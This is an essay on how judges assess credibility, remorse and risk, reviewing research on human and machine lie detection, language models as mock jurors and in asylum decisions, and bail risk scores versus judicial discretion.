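33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* recounts Bingham's list of five ways to appraise a witness, which starts with consistency with agreed or proven facts and puts demeanour last. English appeal courts still defer to trial judges, but Leggatt justified this by the judge's grasp of the detail, by cost and by the parties' expectation that the trial will decide the case. White had used most of these arguments in 1985, so appeal courts in England and the United States could keep deferring to trial judges even if demeanour turned out to be worthless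 as evidence.

### How often people can tell

Psychologists have tested lie detection for decades, usually by asking people to watch or listen to strangers, half of whom are lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 reports on this research in 2006, covering more than 24,000 people. On average, people were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they lean towards believing what they hear. Researchers still use the 54 per cent figure as the human benchmark, as Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) do in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

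The table applies those rates to a judge of average ability who hears 100 witnesses, of whom either 50 or 20 are lying.

| | 50 lying | 20 lying |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and believed | 31 | 49 |
| Honest but disbelieved | 19 | 31 |
| Lying and caught | 23 | 9 |
| Lying but believed | 27 | 11 |
| Correct judgments | 54 | 58 |

In the first column, the judge is right about four more witnesses than a coin toss would be on average. Of the 42 people the judge disbelieves, 23 are lying, so an impression of dishonesty raises the chance that a witness is lying from 50 per cent to about 55. In the second column, 31 of the 40 people the judge disbelieves are telling the truth, and a judge who believed everybody would be right 80 times instead of 58. Nobody knows what share of witnesses lie in court, so it is hard to say which column is closer to real life.

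Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes research in which professionals such as police officers did not detect lies significantly better than other people. In a 1991 experiment by Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, 110 judges scored about 57 per cent when judging whether people in videotaped interviews were lying. DePaulo and colleagues found in 1997 that there was almost no correlation (0.04) between how sure people felt and how often they were right. These results are what one would expect when people practise a skill without learning whether they were right.

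The cues themselves are weak. How far any cue can take a judge depends on how much liars and honest people differ on it. Call the gap between the two groups' averages *g*, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a group. If half the speakers are lying and the judge draws the line midway between the averages, then

accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use this conversion to compare methods. Single features of word choice, which older software counted, have a *g* of about 0.26, which gives 55 per cent. The presence of details that somebody could check has a *g* of 0.49, which gives 60 per cent. Getting to 90 per cent with a single cue would take a gap of about 2.6, wider than the difference in height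 between men and women.

In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible cues to deception. Liars' voices were slightly tenser and higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation or less, so Roberts's quivering voice has some basis as a cue. His break in eye contact has none, because liars looked away no more than honest people did. Liars also gave fewer details, which is now the cue deception researchers accept most widely.

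Lie-detection methods that work rely mainly on what people say. According to Loconte and colleagues' summary, trained people who score a statement for features such as sensory detail are about 70 per cent accurate. Interviewers who make the conversation mentally harder for the speaker are 71 per cent accurate, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary interviews. These methods are far from certain, but questioning witnesses and reading their statements carefully reveals more than watching them does.

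Lies may be easier to detect in a defendant facing prison than in students lying about their friends, who have little to lose. To study lies with real stakes, Verónica Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 121 video clips from public trials for *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (2015). Human viewers were about 62 per cent accurate on them, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), and did worst when the video had no sound. That is better than 54 per cent, so the stakes may matter. But the way the researchers decided who was lying makes this result less reliable, and it affects the machine results even more.

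### Remorse

Remorse matters at sentencing in many legal systems. American federal guidelines reduce the recommended sentence for a defendant who accepts responsibility, and guidelines in England and Wales list remorse as a mitigating factor. In interviews with American jurors from death penalty cases, those who thought the defendant was sorry were more likely to have voted for a life sentence.

Susan Bandes, an American law professor, argues that the law gives weight to remorse without any evidence that people can recognise it in a courtroom. Expressions of emotion vary with culture, and a judge may see lowered eyes as evasive when the defendant's family taught them as a sign of respect. She also points out that there is little evidence that remorseful offenders later commit fewer crimes, so even judging remorse perfectly might not serve the purposes people assume it does.

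Young defendants are particularly easy to misread. A boy who is ashamed and frightened may grin or act bored, especially in front of his friends. The law professor Martha Grace Duncan collected cases of children whose apparent lack of remorse counted against them, and argued that adults expected them to show feeling in ways that children often can't.

Mental illness can also make a person's manner harder to read, because schizophrenia and the drugs that treat it can both make the face and voice less expressive. When Nevada tried David Riggins for murder, the state kept him on a heavy dose of an antipsychotic against his will. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1992. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing separately, worried that such drugs could prevent a defendant from showing remorse or compassion, and noted that in a capital case the jury's view of remorse may decide whether the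 defendant lives.

An experimenter studying lie detection can know who lied and count the errors. Nobody has a record of what a defendant felt, so researchers can't produce an accuracy figure for remorse like Bond and DePaulo's 54 per cent for lies. If Carol apologises to the cashier in a flat voice, she may be indifferent, exhausted or frightened for her son, and the judge won't learn which from later events. Judges therefore get even less feedback about remorse than about honesty. They can also look for remorse in what Carol does, such as pleading guilty early, writing to the cashier or paying back the money. She could do all of this for tactical reasons, but each act takes some effort or sacrifice and leaves a record.

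### What machines find in transcripts, voices and faces

Computers have had some success detecting lies in text. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of such attempts and pooled the results of 3,653 programs. The programs averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy when truths and lies were equally common, close to what trained people achieve by scoring statements by hand. Large language models did no better than simple statistical models once the researchers allowed for differences between studies. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling between 70 and 75 per cent.

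That number probably overstates how accurate the programs would be in a courtroom. About two fifths of the reports used fake reviews, and most programs learned from the same kind of statement that they later judged. Predicted accuracy fell by almost five points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. When there were many more truths than lies, programs on average did worse than a rule that always gave the more common answer. The judge in the second column of the table has the same problem.

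A language model that gets a transcript without any examples does much worse. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models were right 54.6 per cent of the time and answered "true" 58.3 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of truths and lies, this implies they recognised about 63 per cent of the truths and 46 per cent of the lies, close to the 61 and 47 per cent that Bond and DePaulo found for people.

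The study also bears on whether someone can learn lie detection from books. Markowitz and Levine built a small library for each of seven theories of deception, asking the theorists to choose the texts where they could. For half of the judgments, a program searched the library and gave the model the six most relevant passages before it answered. These passages made no difference to accuracy. The instructions always described the theory, and the choice of theory affected accuracy a little and how often the models believed a statement much more. Models with instructions based on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally tell the truth and expect it of others, believed 88 per cent of statements. Models with instructions based on the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, believed only 32 per cent. The theories seem to have given the models a rule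 for what to do when they couldn't tell whether a statement was true.

Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock found in 2024 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost every statement true, even with a prompt meant to make them suspicious. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that asking small models to reason step by step made them call more statements lies, while larger models leaned towards "true" whatever the prompt and were not notably more accurate. When Markowitz and Levine showed Gemini 1.5 Flash videos, it tended to judge that people talking about their friends were honest and that people being questioned about cheating were lying. Telling it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made little difference. A court could therefore change how many witnesses a model judged honest by rewording the prompt, without making its judgments more accurate.

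None of the four models in the 2026 test was among the strongest available at the end of that year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three, so some improvement is possible, but it was also the most likely to judge people honest.

Results on the courtroom clips look far better. Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts with some labelled examples from the same collection, and it got almost 80 per cent right. The same method got 56 per cent right on laboratory videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent accuracy on the courtroom clips for a system that uses sound and video. Other researchers have reported accuracy as high as 99 per cent.

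Pérez-Rosas and colleagues labelled clips by the outcome of the trial, so a guilty verdict generally marked the defendant's statement as a lie, and an acquittal or exoneration marked it as the truth. But a verdict is what a judge or jury believed. If jurors convict people for looking shifty, those people's statements are labelled deceptive, and a program that learns from the clips will score well by reproducing the jurors' prejudice. The human viewers' 62 per cent may likewise reflect agreement with the jurors.

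The collection is also very small, so a program can pick up patterns that have nothing to do with lying. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya trained a program to guess the sex of the person in each clip, then labeled every woman a liar and every man honest. This worked as a substitute for detecting lies because sex happened to correlate with lying in the clips. Other video collections are not much larger. *DeceptionX* (2026) lists three with between 146 and 325 clips each, two from laboratories and one from public speeches.

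A new setting is a better test of these systems, and they perform poorly in one. *DecepGPT* trained a system on two collections and tested it on a third, where it averaged 60 per cent. A version without the system's two main improvements averaged 52 per cent. *SVC 2026* (2026), which sets out a competition on this problem, notes that systems trained on laboratory video often fail in real-world settings. Each use in court would be a new setting, with a different camera and a different kind of witness.

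General-purpose models that take in video did especially badly in Miah and colleagues' tests. Without sound or transcript, two of them scored 51 and 52 per cent on the trial clips. One described a witness as calm, with few hand gestures or head movements, when human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex movements of both hands. The researchers blame this partly on the small number of frames that the models process. A model given the audio reached 67 per cent on the trial clips but 49 per cent on the laboratory ones. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones process video and audio better. That would help a model detect a witness's nod, but it wouldn't make nodding a sign of lying.

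None of these collections tests remorse. A developer could train a model to predict whether observers think a defendant is sorry, but it would learn the observers' mistakes too, just as a program trained on verdicts learns the mistakes in them.

### Information or noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use U for the real evidence that a judge has but nobody wrote in the file, and ε for the noise that comes with being in the room. As a guide to honesty, demeanour is almost all ε, and the small part that is real is easy to overuse. For example, a judge who has read Carol's account and the hospital letter might think it 70 per cent likely that she is telling the truth, then lower that estimate too far because she seems to be lying when she testifies.

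At Bond and DePaulo's rates, people judge 47 per cent of liars and 39 per cent of honest people to be lying. So the impression that Carol is lying should lower the judge's estimate that she is honest from 70 per cent to about 66. Even that drop overstates what demeanour alone reveals, since most of the people in those experiments could hear the words as well. A judge who goes from believing Carol to disbelieving her because of how she looked has relied on something that barely distinguishes liars from honest people.

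Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as evidence, and it may be when it takes the form of an early plea or returned money, which can be recorded in the file. A lowered voice or a tear might also carry information, but no one has shown that it does, and judges have no way to find out which of their readings were right. Until someone finds a way to check, it is safer to assume that remorse read from the face is noise, and that relying on it most harms defendants who are young, ill or foreign to the judge.

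Tone is the exception when it helps show what someone meant. The meaning of Boone's remark about the new bride depended on whether she was joking, and the transcript left that out. This information was missing only because the court relied on paper. With a sound recording, the appeal judges could have heard the remark for themselves.

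## Judging whether an account is plausible

Lord Justice Leggatt told judges to test what a witness says against the other evidence and the known facts, and a judge can do most of that from a transcript. Suppose Carol Dunn's excuse for missing her hearing reaches the judge as a typed statement. The judge can check whether her account is consistent. She told the court clerk the next day that she had spent four hours in the emergency room, but now she writes six. The judge can also look for details, especially ones that can be checked, such as the name of the nurse who treated her son. A discharge note with a time on it, or her phone company's records, would support or contradict her story. Without such evidence, the judge can consider how people usually behave, and ask whether a mother who cared about her court date would have borrowed a phone from someone in the crowded waiting room.

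A written record such as a discharge note would outweigh everything else on this list. But many honest people have no such document, and then the decision depends on what the judge thinks frightened parents do. The file doesn't cover that, so the judge draws on their own life and on earlier cases. This experience also affects the earlier steps. The change from four hours to six counts against Carol only if honest people usually remember durations well, which is another belief about people.

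Some arithmetic shows how much depends on such beliefs. For any feature of an account, such as a delay or a contradiction,

odds of truth after noticing it = odds before × (share of true accounts with the feature ÷ share of false accounts with it)

Suppose a woman reports an assault after ten years, and the judge initially sees a 50 per cent chance that she is telling the truth. The judge believes that one genuine victim in ten would wait that long, and four false accusers in ten. The odds that she is telling the truth then fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a 20 per cent chance. If four genuine victims in ten actually wait that long, the delay is no evidence either way, and the chance should have stayed at 50 per cent. These figures are invented. In real cases nobody has a good figure for false accounts, because researchers can seldom establish which accounts are false, so judges guess both shares from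 what they have seen or heard.

### Late complaints of sexual abuse

The Model Penal Code of 1962, American draft legislation from which many states borrowed, barred prosecution for a sexual offence unless somebody had told the authorities within three months, with some allowance for children. The rule relied on a guess that seems natural, that a person who has suffered something terrible will say so at once.

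Many victims of abuse don't tell anyone promptly. Survivors who spoke privately to Australia's Royal Commission on child abuse had taken 23.9 years on average to tell anyone. That figure is probably not typical, since people who told someone early had less reason to seek out an inquiry decades later, and people who never told anyone aren't counted. But it shows that a delay of many years is ordinary among people with serious complaints. Children may depend on the abuser, fear that nobody will believe them, or not understand what happened until they are older.

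The old belief still affects jurors, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Rape myths and juror decision-making in sexual assault cases* (Bouillaut, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) pooled 20 mock-jury studies with 7,682 participants. People who accepted more myths about rape blamed the victim more, with a correlation of 0.52. They also tended to think the defendant less guilty, but that correlation was only −0.16, so acceptance of the myths accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in judgments of guilt. The results varied a lot from study to study.

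A judge can learn all of this without having been abused. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, the country's asylum tribunal, tells its members in a written guideline that expecting survivors of sexual violence to report it promptly rests on "myths, stereotypes, and incorrect assumptions". In another guideline, it warns them not to disbelieve people merely for disclosing their sexual orientation late, since some fear reprisals and others take years to accept it themselves.

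In March 2026 Canada's parliament passed a law under which anyone who claims asylum more than a year after first entering the country loses the right to a hearing before the Immigration and Refugee Board. An immigration officer decides the claim instead, usually on paper. Ministers argued that genuine refugees claim promptly. Rehaag (2026), in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, tested that argument on nearly 29,000 published decisions. About one claimant in nine had waited more than a year, and claims about gender or sexual orientation were significantly overrepresented among the late ones. When the Board refused these late claims, appeal bodies and courts overturned its decisions more often than they did for other late claims. Late claims on other grounds did somewhat worse on review than prompt ones.

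This result supports the guidelines, but delay can still be evidence. A judge may learn something from a year's silence by a man who says he fled a political party, but little from the same silence by a man who has never told anyone that he is gay. The result is also limited because published decisions are not a random sample, and a reversal shows only that a second decision-maker disagreed with the first, possibly on a legal point. Even so, a rule that treats every late claimant alike ignores the distinction that the Board had asked its members to make.

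### Accounts that change after trauma

Asylum seekers usually have to tell their story several times, to a border officer, an interviewer and then a judge, and officials compare the versions. In 2002 Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner published a study of how useful that comparison is. They interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice about the same events, weeks or months apart. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain and had little reason to lie. Their accounts often changed between interviews, more in peripheral details than in central ones. Those with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress had more discrepancies when the interviews were further apart.

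So a judge who treats a changed account as a sign of lying may be penalising people for illness and for the tribunal's own delays. A lack of detail is misleading too. Liars tend to give fewer details, but Belinda Graham, Herlihy and Chris Brewin found that refugees with post-traumatic stress and depression also recalled fewer specific memories than those without. Diana Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin found that refugees who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty in disclosing personal matters to British officials. People may therefore not mention the worst thing that happened to them until a later interview, when it can look like an embellishment.

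These studies are small, but they show that a high share of true accounts contain contradictions, particularly among people with the strongest claims. A judge who has never encountered severe trauma may assume that almost none do. Contradictions could still help a judge tell true accounts from invented ones, because invented ones may change even more.

Judges differ in what they accept. *Refugee Roulette*, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. The differences have persisted. Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reprints figures up to September 2024 from TRAC, a group that collects American government records. In San Francisco, one judge had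 denied 1.3 per cent of claims and another 91.6 per cent.

Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (2019) charts the *Refugee Roulette* data by judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent. The rate was 64 per cent for women who had worked for a non-governmental organisation and 46 per cent for those who had worked for the immigration authorities. For men, the corresponding rates were 43 per cent and about 36 per cent.

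Judges' lives may affect whom they believe, but there are other possible explanations for this pattern. Lawyers choose these careers, so their views may have differed beforehand. Caseloads differ too. In TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, judges denied asylum to 93 per cent of Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi but to 57 per cent of those who spoke Mam. Asylum judges also decide more than whether a story is true. For *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), refugee-law experts labelled 273 rulings by Denmark's appeals board. In about two thirds of the refusals, the board had found the applicant not credible. In the rest, it had made no finding on credibility, or had believed the applicant but thought there was too little danger or no legal ground for protection. Two American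 judges may likewise differ partly because they disagree over how much danger is enough.

### Belief and prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's social group. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. Her injuries suggest a left-handed attacker, and his left arm is useless, but the white jurors cannot bring themselves to take his word over hers.

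Fricker thinks hearers usually see a speaker as more or less trustworthy straight away, rather than working out credibility step by step as in the formula above. They use a sensitivity that they absorb from the people around them and adjust when their own experience contradicts it. Experience can therefore cause prejudice, as growing up in Alabama did for the jurors, or correct it, as knowing Robinson well might have done. Fricker argues that hearers who suspect their reaction is prejudiced should raise the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice. This is hard because they have to guess how much the prejudice lowered it.

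People also can't predict the direction of the distortion from common sense. Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments*, asked people to judge asylum claims based on sexual orientation. Participants who saw an applicant as more competent believed the applicant less, perhaps because they thought a capable person would be better at deceiving them. How warm the applicant seemed made no difference. A lawyer who coaches a client to appear organised and articulate could therefore make the client less likely to be believed.

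### Language models as jurors

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that language models are poorly equipped to judge whether an account is plausible, because their knowledge comes from text and they have no lived experience or "innate sense of real-world plausibility". Giving models and people the same case and comparing their judgments would test this claim, at least in part.

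*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a mock trial for sexual assault that Fraser and colleagues had earlier given to human jurors. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, read an eight-page transcript in 24 versions. The versions differed in the defendant's race and job, whether one person or five accused him, and how long the accuser had waited to report (5, 20 or 35 years). Of the models' 2,304 verdicts, 21 per cent were guilty, compared with 49 per cent among the human jurors.

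The models acquitted, but not because they disbelieved the accuser. On average, they put the probability that the defendant was guilty at 64 per cent, while the humans put it at 59. If the estimates followed a bell curve and each group convicted above a fixed threshold, that threshold was about 74 per cent for the models and about 59 for the humans. Neither is very high for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the models' threshold is closer to that standard. The models' estimates also varied less than half as much as the humans'.

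Fraser's jurors hardly reacted to a delay in making the complaint, but the models' odds of convicting were 1.6 times as high after a delay of five years as after 35. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted least. When GPT-4o and o1 were shown two transcripts that differed only in the delay, they always picked the defendant in the case with the shorter delay as more likely to be guilty. The models rated the accuser's memory as weaker after a longer delay, and this seems to explain part of the effect. Weaker memory is a more defensible reason to doubt an accuser than the idea that real victims speak up at once, since memories do fade over 35 years. But a judge could still hold the delay against a complainant for this reason, and the harm to the complainant would be the same.

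Sun and colleagues also asked the models whether trauma makes a memory weaker or stronger. Someone who thinks that traumatic memories last should give less weight to a delay, but the stronger the models rated traumatic memory, the more a long delay lowered their estimate of guilt. Although the effect was only a point or two on a 100-point scale, it is a reason not to judge a model by what it can state about psychology, since correct answers to the general question didn't carry over to the verdict.

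*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 (two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on short vignettes and compared their answers with published results for people. People tend to rate someone as more moral simply for having been a victim. When a classmate broke a student's tablet, people rated the student's morality half a point higher on a nine-point scale than when nothing happened. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

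Human raters give about 0.9 of a point less of that credit to an assault victim who first consented to intimacy and then asked the man to stop than to one who never consented. The models appeared not to make this distinction. But only the two ChatGPT models answered in both conditions, because the others refused too often to score the victim who had never consented. Both gave nine out of nine each time, and scores at the top of the scale can't show much about whether they rate the two victims differently. The vignettes also state the assault as a fact, so they test how the models rate a victim, not whether they would have believed her.

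Liu's test of credentials is closer to a test of credibility. An expert from either Yale or Ohio State testifies about a defendant's mental state, and the reader rates how likely a death sentence is. The choice of university moved human ratings by 1.5 points out of ten and the models' by 0.1 to 0.6, apart from Claude, which declined to answer. If the testimony is the same, being less influenced by a famous university is an improvement on human jurors. But the smaller differences could easily be chance, since there were ten answers per prompt and ratings in the same test ran from three to nine.

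Models have changed a great deal since these experiments. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, also concluded that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini did not faithfully reproduce how jurors reason, but a model could fail at that and still be good at judging whether an account is plausible.

### Models and asylum claims

Testing whether a model believes the right asylum seekers is harder, because researchers rarely know who told the truth. *Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Americans chose between pairs of invented immigrants, with the models judging 10,000 pairs. Both the models and the humans favoured people fleeing persecution. But GPT-4 almost always rejected anyone who had once entered the country without permission, whereas for humans this lowered the chance of selection by 29 percentage points. GPT-4 explained that unauthorised entry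 indicated disregard for legal processes. That background belief is misleading, because people fleeing a government often can't get a visa from any country. The models are old, and they were choosing immigrants rather than weighing testimony, but a test of current models could start by checking for that belief.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the British Home Office already uses GPT-4o to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, and argues that this could be unlawful. A summary can affect how plausible an account seems without expressing any view on it. If the applicant gives two dates for the same event and the model reports only one, the caseworker deciding the claim never sees the contradiction. If the model lists the contradiction but leaves out the applicant's halting explanation, the contradiction looks worse than it was.

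Models are much better at reading what other people have decided. Rehaag used a freely available model, Qwen3.5, to sort the Canadian rulings. In a sample of 555 cases, it agreed with the stronger Claude Fable 5 on the outcome in all but one. They agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether the claim was late, which often took some inference. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found 21 smaller models imperfect and inconsistent at spotting credibility findings in Danish, a task on which two human experts agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

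### What a model has read

A judge who hears asylum cases for twenty years may meet several thousand applicants, most of them from a few countries. A language model has been trained on survivors' memoirs, court rulings from dozens of countries and, very probably, the research on trauma and memory. Such broad training seems to help with general beliefs about people. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people fell for such myths more than models did, even though models learn from internet text that contains both the myths and their refutations. One of the myths is that a polygraph reliably detects lies.

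Models, however, read about an unrepresentative sample of asylum seekers and victims. Rehaag notes that for years the Canadian Board did not usually write reasons when it granted protection, and that the first-instance rulings it published lean heavily towards refusals. A model that learned from those rulings would have seen far more explanations for disbelieving an account than for believing one, and could easily imitate the officials' fluent language of disbelief.

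The successful stories are also unusual. Eastwood (2026) studied American asylum lawyers and describes how they turn clients' experiences into linear stories with a coherent, trustworthy protagonist whom a judge can come to know almost like a character in a novel. If these are the accounts that win and get written up, a reader who knows asylum only from texts may come to expect true stories to be tidy, although those told by Herlihy's refugees were not. An experienced interviewer has at least heard untidy accounts, but a judge who meets applicants only after their lawyers have prepared them may have the same problem as a language model.

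Models can pick up stereotypes in the same way. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a model may repeat victim-blaming language from its training text or the officers' statements it summarises. There is evidence of this from a related field. Omnicuris, a medical education site, reports that some models in a May 2026 study by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues reproduced rape myths when asked about intimate images shared without consent.

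A court could give a model the Canadian Board's guidelines along with the file, as the Board does with its own members. The guidelines would supply the missing belief about delay, but the model might then believe more complaints without judging them more accurately. When Markowitz and Levine gave models theories of deception, the number of statements the models believed changed far more than their accuracy did. A fair test of the guidelines should therefore check, as with judges who have daughters, whether a model that has read them believes well-supported late complaints more often and weak ones no more often than before.

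## Predicting flight and reoffending in bail decisions

The judge still has to decide whether to release Carol Dunn again before trial, however much of her story about the hospital the judge believes. To decide, the judge must predict whether she will miss another hearing or commit a crime, and choose how much risk to accept, which depends on how bad the judge thinks each kind of mistake is.

Call the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved *W*, and the harm of releasing someone who then disappears or offends *L*. Releasing Carol does less expected harm than jailing her when

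risk × *L* < (1 − risk) × *W*

or, rearranged, when her risk is below *W* / (*W* + *L*). A judge who thinks the two harms are equal should release anybody whose risk is under 50 per cent. If the judge thinks a missed hearing is four times as bad as a needless spell in jail, the limit falls to 20 per cent. Two judges who both put Carol's risk at 30 per cent could therefore disagree about releasing her without either having made a bad forecast, and childhood riots may have made judges in Uttar Pradesh stricter in just this way.

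Many American courts use a scoring tool to make the forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools that courts use before trial. Given one defendant who later failed, for instance by missing court or getting arrested again, and one who did not, the tools gave the first the higher score between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The designers also have to pick the score at which the tool recommends jail, which settles the question of *W* and *L* in advance for every defendant.

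### What a courtroom cue is worth

Scores this imprecise leave a judge plenty of room to improve on them. Suppose 100 defendants all have a recorded risk of 20 per cent and the judge can release 50. If the judge has only the score to go on, about 10 of those released will fail, whichever 50 are chosen.

Suppose the judge notices something in the courtroom, such as a sister who offers to drive the defendant to the next hearing. If this cue divides the 100 defendants into 50 with a 10 per cent risk and 50 with a 30 per cent risk, releasing the safer half leads to 5 failures instead of 10. If the cue is noise, such as a nervous manner, using it to choose which 50 to release leads to 10 failures, the same as choosing at random. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the predictive cue belongs to U and the noise to ε.

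Noise is harmless in this example only because the file contains no further information about risk. If the file instead put 50 of the defendants at 10 per cent and 50 at 30 per cent, a judge who followed it and released the 50 lower-risk defendants could expect 5 failures. A judge who let a meaningless impression replace 20 of them with 20 higher-risk defendants could expect 9, with 3 among the 30 lower-risk defendants and 6 among the 20 higher-risk ones. A useful cue and a useless one may feel exactly alike to the judge.

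### Comparing judges with machines

To find out which kind of cue judges rely on, researchers have to compare the judges' decisions with what defendants went on to do. But nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so when a judge jails someone a program would have released, researchers can't directly tell which was right.

A program that learns only from released defendants can misjudge the ones who were jailed. If judges jail defendants who come to court drunk, the released defendants with the same records will be the sober ones, and a program that learns from them will underestimate the risk of releasing the drunk ones. Judges may also have aims that the program's predictions don't cover. A judge might care more about preventing a few violent crimes than many missed hearings, and would look careless to researchers who counted only missed hearings.

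*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for this research. It used arrests in New York City, where it is more or less chance which judge a defendant comes before, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The program chooses 10 more defendants to jail, the ones it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. The other 80 were all released, so their outcomes are known and can be compared with those of the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the program's 80 failed, the program was better than the strict judge at choosing whom else to jail.

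In a simulation, following the program instead of the judges cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, because New York law directed judges to consider flight risk and not dangerousness, though violent crime fell too. Both figures depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done from similar defendants who were released, so the problem of the drunk defendants is only partly solved.

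Kleinberg and colleagues also built a program that predicted judges' decisions, rather than defendants' behaviour, from the recorded information. When they used those predictions to choose whom to release, the results were better than the judges' own. The program had learned what judges usually do with a given kind of file, and it left out whatever made a particular judge depart from that on a particular day. If those departures had mostly come from real evidence, leaving them out would have made the decisions worse.

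Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objected to how much this comparison assumes. By pooling the city's judges, Kleinberg and colleagues treated them as having the same values and the same sort of extra information. Rambachan examined New York's decisions judge by judge and asked, more cautiously, whether any set of values, together with any evidence the judge might have picked up in court, could explain that judge's choices.

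Without further assumptions, any bail decision could be justified by something only the judge knew. Rambachan therefore assumes that facts such as a history of missed hearings matter to a judge only as signs of risk, while race may matter in other ways. Because judges are assigned at random, it is then possible to estimate the highest rate at which the jailed defendants could have missed court. The test looks for judges who release higher-risk defendants while jailing lower-risk ones of the same race. For example, a judge might release one kind of defendant who misses court 40 per cent of the time and jail another kind who would have missed it at most 30 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, neither private information nor personal leniency can justify those decisions.

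At least 20 per cent of the judges failed. The share who made mistakes could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes without making one so blatant. The judges who failed distinguished too little between defendants with very low-risk records and those with very high-risk records. Rambachan estimated that letting an algorithm make those judges' decisions at the two extremes would do at least as well as leaving them to the judges, and would improve the worst-case result by up to 20 per cent. Replacing judges entirely could make the worst-case result up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how one weighs missed hearings against time in jail. The case for using algorithms is therefore much more modest than the 2018 simulation suggested.

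Part of what judges add to the information in the case file is racial discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate that it accounts for about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York. Their definition includes treating race as a sign of risk as well as racial bias.

### When judges override a score

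Courts that use risk scores generally leave the final decision to the judge, so it matters whether judges improve on the score when they depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Judges jailed 12 per cent of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended jailing. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, so it is harder to attribute any poor results to other aims.

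A judge who overrides the score may rank defendants in the same order but want to release more or fewer of them, or may disagree about who is risky. To separate these, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For example, they matched a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the score only in strictness would release the same people as the rule, so any difference comes from how the judge and the score rank defendants.

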